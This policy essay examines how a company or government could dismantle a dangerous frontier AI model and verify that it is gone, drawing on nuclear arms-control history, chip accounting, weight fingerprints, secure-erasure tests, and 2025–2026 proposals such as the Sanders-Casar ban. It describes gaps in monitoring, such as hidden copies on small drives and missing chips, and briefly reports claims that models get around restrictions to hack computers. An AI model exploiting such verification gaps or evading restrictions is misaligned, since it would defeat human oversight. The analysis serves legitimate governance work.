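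The sceptics' argument is also stronger for AI as a whole than for a particular model or ability. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers had separated them from chemical weapons, which the military wanted to keep. An AI company might give up one model, or one ability such as giving detailed help with pathogens, without leaving the business.

A substitute may be more dangerous than what it replaces. Nixon could do without biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons, and an AI company can do without last year's model because it has a stronger one. The historical cases are good reason to expect that owners will remove models they have outgrown, but much less reason to expect that they will remove their most capable model.

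### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is fundamentally misleading. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and set out the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and the technology changes quickly. After the bombing of Hiroshima, governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but no event has produced similar agreement about AI.

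Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because some researchers use it to look for warnings, not just for nuclear policies to copy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They conclude that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. He infers that an AI developer's rivals would stay close behind even if its security were very strict.

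Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the concept of mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because neither could survive a war. In their version, states would hold back from a race to superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure. Other researchers cite the Baruch Plan as a precedent for taking radical proposals seriously, even though it failed.

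Hatz makes a good case for using history as a warning. If inspectors struggled to find hidden uranium, they will probably struggle more to find hidden files. Concepts borrowed from past cases need more care, because they can rest on assumptions that do not hold for AI. For example, sabotaging a data centre might delay the training of a new model, but it would not destroy copies of an existing one stored elsewhere.

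Her selection also favours works that accept the comparison, because she included only those that discuss a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. A short article rejecting the whole idea would not be among the 43. Most of the works concern the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international agreements or domestic safety rules, and they contain little about how an owner might dismantle a capability it already has.

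### Dismantling one frontier model

Suppose a company finds that its leading model can reliably help people make biological weapons, and agrees with its government to dismantle the model as South Africa dismantled its bombs. The company would have to deal with each layer of the capability.

| Layer | What the company would have to do | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Devices: weights and backups | Erase the final file, copies on the servers that run it, snapshots saved during training, compressed and customised versions, and backups | A stolen or forgotten copy |
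| Devices: distilled models | Trace every model trained on its outputs, then delete or replace it | Models that outsiders had trained, and saved outputs |
| Materials: training data | Delete the cleaned text, human ratings and practice problems | The public sources of much of the text |
| Designs and records: code | Delete the training code, settings and notes on failed attempts | Published methods, and code that other products share |
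| Production plant: chips | Destroy the chips, or move them to other work under monitoring | Chips that other companies own |
| Skilled people | Move staff to other work and restrict what they may build | What they remember |
| Organisation | End the project and promise not to restart it | A company that still wants to compete |

South Africa could shred its bomb designs because it had no other use for them. An AI company uses much of the same code, data and equipment for all its models, so destroying everything that helped make a dangerous model might force it out of the frontier AI business. If it deleted only the weights, it could train a similar model. The most it could do and stay in business is probably to delete the weights, remove material on the dangerous subject from its training data, and accept monitoring of its chips.

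Companies often distill their best model by training smaller, cheaper models on its outputs, and they may also use those outputs to train its successor. Any of these models might have inherited the dangerous skill, so the company would have to test each one. An order as broad as the FTC's against Everalbum could remove most of a product line, but a narrower order could leave the skill in another model.

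Kelley's advice to examine evidence before destroying it is hard to follow here, because the most important evidence is the weights file that has to be destroyed. Before erasing the file, the company could calculate its digital fingerprint, as French specialists did with Iraqi hard drives. Nobody could rebuild the model from the fingerprint, but inspectors could later use it to recognise an identical copy.

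Inspectors would also need to know that the company had handed over the real model and not a weaker dummy. While the model was still in public use, they could send it test questions and record the answers, then run the same questions on the file the company handed over. Close agreement would be good evidence that the file was genuine. They would not need the information barriers that engineers designed for warheads, because they could compare answers without reading the weights. However, a match would not show how many copies the company had made.

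Staff would be the hardest layer to control because engineers would still remember how they trained a model. A democratic government could restrict what work they do next, but those restrictions would be difficult to enforce if they moved to a competitor in another country.

### Checking that the model is gone

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) made an early and fairly optimistic case that states could verify limits on AI. He examined non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. For each type of agreement, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. This record is encouraging but limited, because Baker found only a few known attempts at serious cheating under the strongest systems, and some successful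 cheating might remain undetected.

Baker expected AI companies and governments to object to inspections because of secrecy, cost and lack of precedent. He argued that states had overcome similar objections before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. By his rough calculations, inspecting the chips in large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. But his optimism depended on preparation. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and states would have to start with a limited system they could expand.

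Baker was considering rules for training new models on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could check such rules partly by counting, much as they did with uranium:

missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips confirmed destroyed

In a hypothetical case, manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips. Inspectors find 960,000 and confirm that 25,000 were destroyed, which leaves 15,000 missing. Developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so someone with the missing chips would struggle to train a comparable model quickly. Running a finished model takes far fewer. If one copy needs a server with eight chips, the missing chips could run 1,875 copies. Inspectors can therefore count chips accurately enough to make secret training unlikely and still have almost no evidence about whether someone is secretly using a model that its owner claims to have deleted.

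Data-centre monitoring has a similar limit. Large sites use a great deal of electricity and need cooling equipment that satellites can often see, and inspectors inside could check what the chips are doing. A few servers in an ordinary office would be much harder to notice. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under the first START treaty, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and could examine any vehicle or container big enough to hold a treaty-limited item. Such checks would be much harder for AI models, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

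An inspector can check more directly that a device has erased a file by using a technique called proof of secure erasure. The inspector disconnects the device and sends it enough random data to fill its whole memory. The inspector then sends a new number, and the device has to compute a fingerprint from that number and all the random data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with ten terabytes of memory could not keep a two-terabyte model and also store everything it needed to compute the right fingerprint. The test works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device really has and can stop it from getting help from another machine.

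Even a perfect test covers only one device, and it could not reveal whether the owner had copied the file the day before. Missing uranium leaves a gap in a plant's accounts, but copying a file leaves the original intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Access logs might show that a copy was made, but the owner controls the logs, and a thief might have avoided them.

Inspectors would therefore have to combine several weaker forms of evidence. They could interview staff separately, protect employees who report hidden copies, examine backup records, and watch for online services whose answers resemble the deleted model's. Severe penalties would discourage cheating. Together these measures could make a secret copy unlikely, especially at a company where many employees would have to keep quiet.

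Even a company that had really erased its model might remain under suspicion for years, as Iraq did after 1991. Governments should agree beforehand on what evidence they will accept, because a company that expects permanent suspicion has less reason to cooperate.

### Agreements to stop future models

Recent proposals for international agreements focus on preventing new models, which is easier to verify than deletion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", under which states would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. States would also track chips from the factory to the buyer, check customers' identities, restrict exports, and require chips with built-in limits or licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready and that the political will may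 be lacking.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that a fixed limit on computing would weaken as training methods improved, so they would have experts lower it regularly, using tests of what new models can do. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer under an unchanged limit could, after two years, match a model that had once needed eight times as much computing.

Most of these measures would not affect existing models. Chip licences are a partial exception, because models need chips to run and a regulator could refuse a licence to anyone running a forbidden model. But the many chips already in use would lack the necessary controls, so the regulator would have to find and replace them first.

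Finke asked how such an agreement should end, which earlier proposals had mostly neglected. He surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific conditions for ending all its restrictions. They mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Members could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to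 react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

The notice period makes sense for a limit on training but creates a problem for dismantlement. A government that might leave in four months would want to keep its best weights in storage, because retraining them would take months. The American reserve of warheads served a similar purpose. Sealed storage under joint control might persuade more governments to sign, though it would also leave a complete copy for someone to steal.

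Inspections can end before an agreement does. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. A long interruption would be especially damaging to a chip registry, because manufacturers would keep making chips and owners could move them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Work on models trained with at least 10^25 calculations would stop immediately. It could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was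 fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a federal charter. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The pause would mainly affect future work, but another part of the bill may require companies to give up models they already have. According to Reason, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and that they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

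Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its argument from the bill's wording is strong, because a company can stop possessing a model only by deleting it or handing it over. The sponsors may have intended something milder, since Stan reports that their summary presents one such trait, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. If Congress wants to remove existing models, it should say so directly and specify which copies, distilled versions and records the owner must destroy. Otherwise, it should take "possess" out of the ban on precursors.

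Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, including one who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

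Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, also argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligent AI now and not wait for another warning. History gives this argument mixed support. Stopping a capability before it exists has been far more common than dismantling it afterwards. But governments have often strengthened controls only after a shock, as they did when inspectors discovered how close Iraq had come to a nuclear bomb. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 British members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach.

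The main objection to a ban is that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the think tank ITIF, argues that it could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Nixon faced no comparable objection to giving up anthrax bombs, because nobody outside the military benefited from them. Castro's argument is stronger against a general ban than against removing one dangerous model, since other models could provide most of the same benefits.

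Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, thinks it goes too far for one country to ban superintelligence permanently. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. Sanders and Casar also want a worldwide ban, which would answer his objection to one country acting alone, but American law cannot bring one about by itself.

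### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

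The delay is short enough that American companies might accept it even if China did not take part. If they started seven months ahead, a single 90-day wait would use up a little less than half that lead. Repeated waits could use up the rest unless Chinese companies also slowed down. Permanent evaluators could have a more lasting effect, because they would give governments the kind of limited inspection system that Baker thought should come first.

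David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He has a reasonable point, since a large company can afford evaluators and long assessments more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic would also be free to keep selling its existing models. But the government could block Anthropic's training as well as its rivals', and Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by applying the rules only to the most expensive models. The plan's prospects are uncertain because Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

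| Proposal | Would it stop future models? | Would it remove existing ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button (2025) | Yes, above a limit on training | Not directly |
| Finke's agreement (2026) | It would slow them for at least five years, unless members withdrew | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Yes, some permanently and others until new rules exist | Possibly, through the ban on possession |
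| Amodei's plan (2026) | Only those the government blocked | No |

The European Union's power to recall a model falls between these categories, because a recall can end sales without requiring deletion. No proposal offers a practical way to recover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments can restrict new versions of these models and the chips that run them, and prepare for the harm that existing copies might cause.
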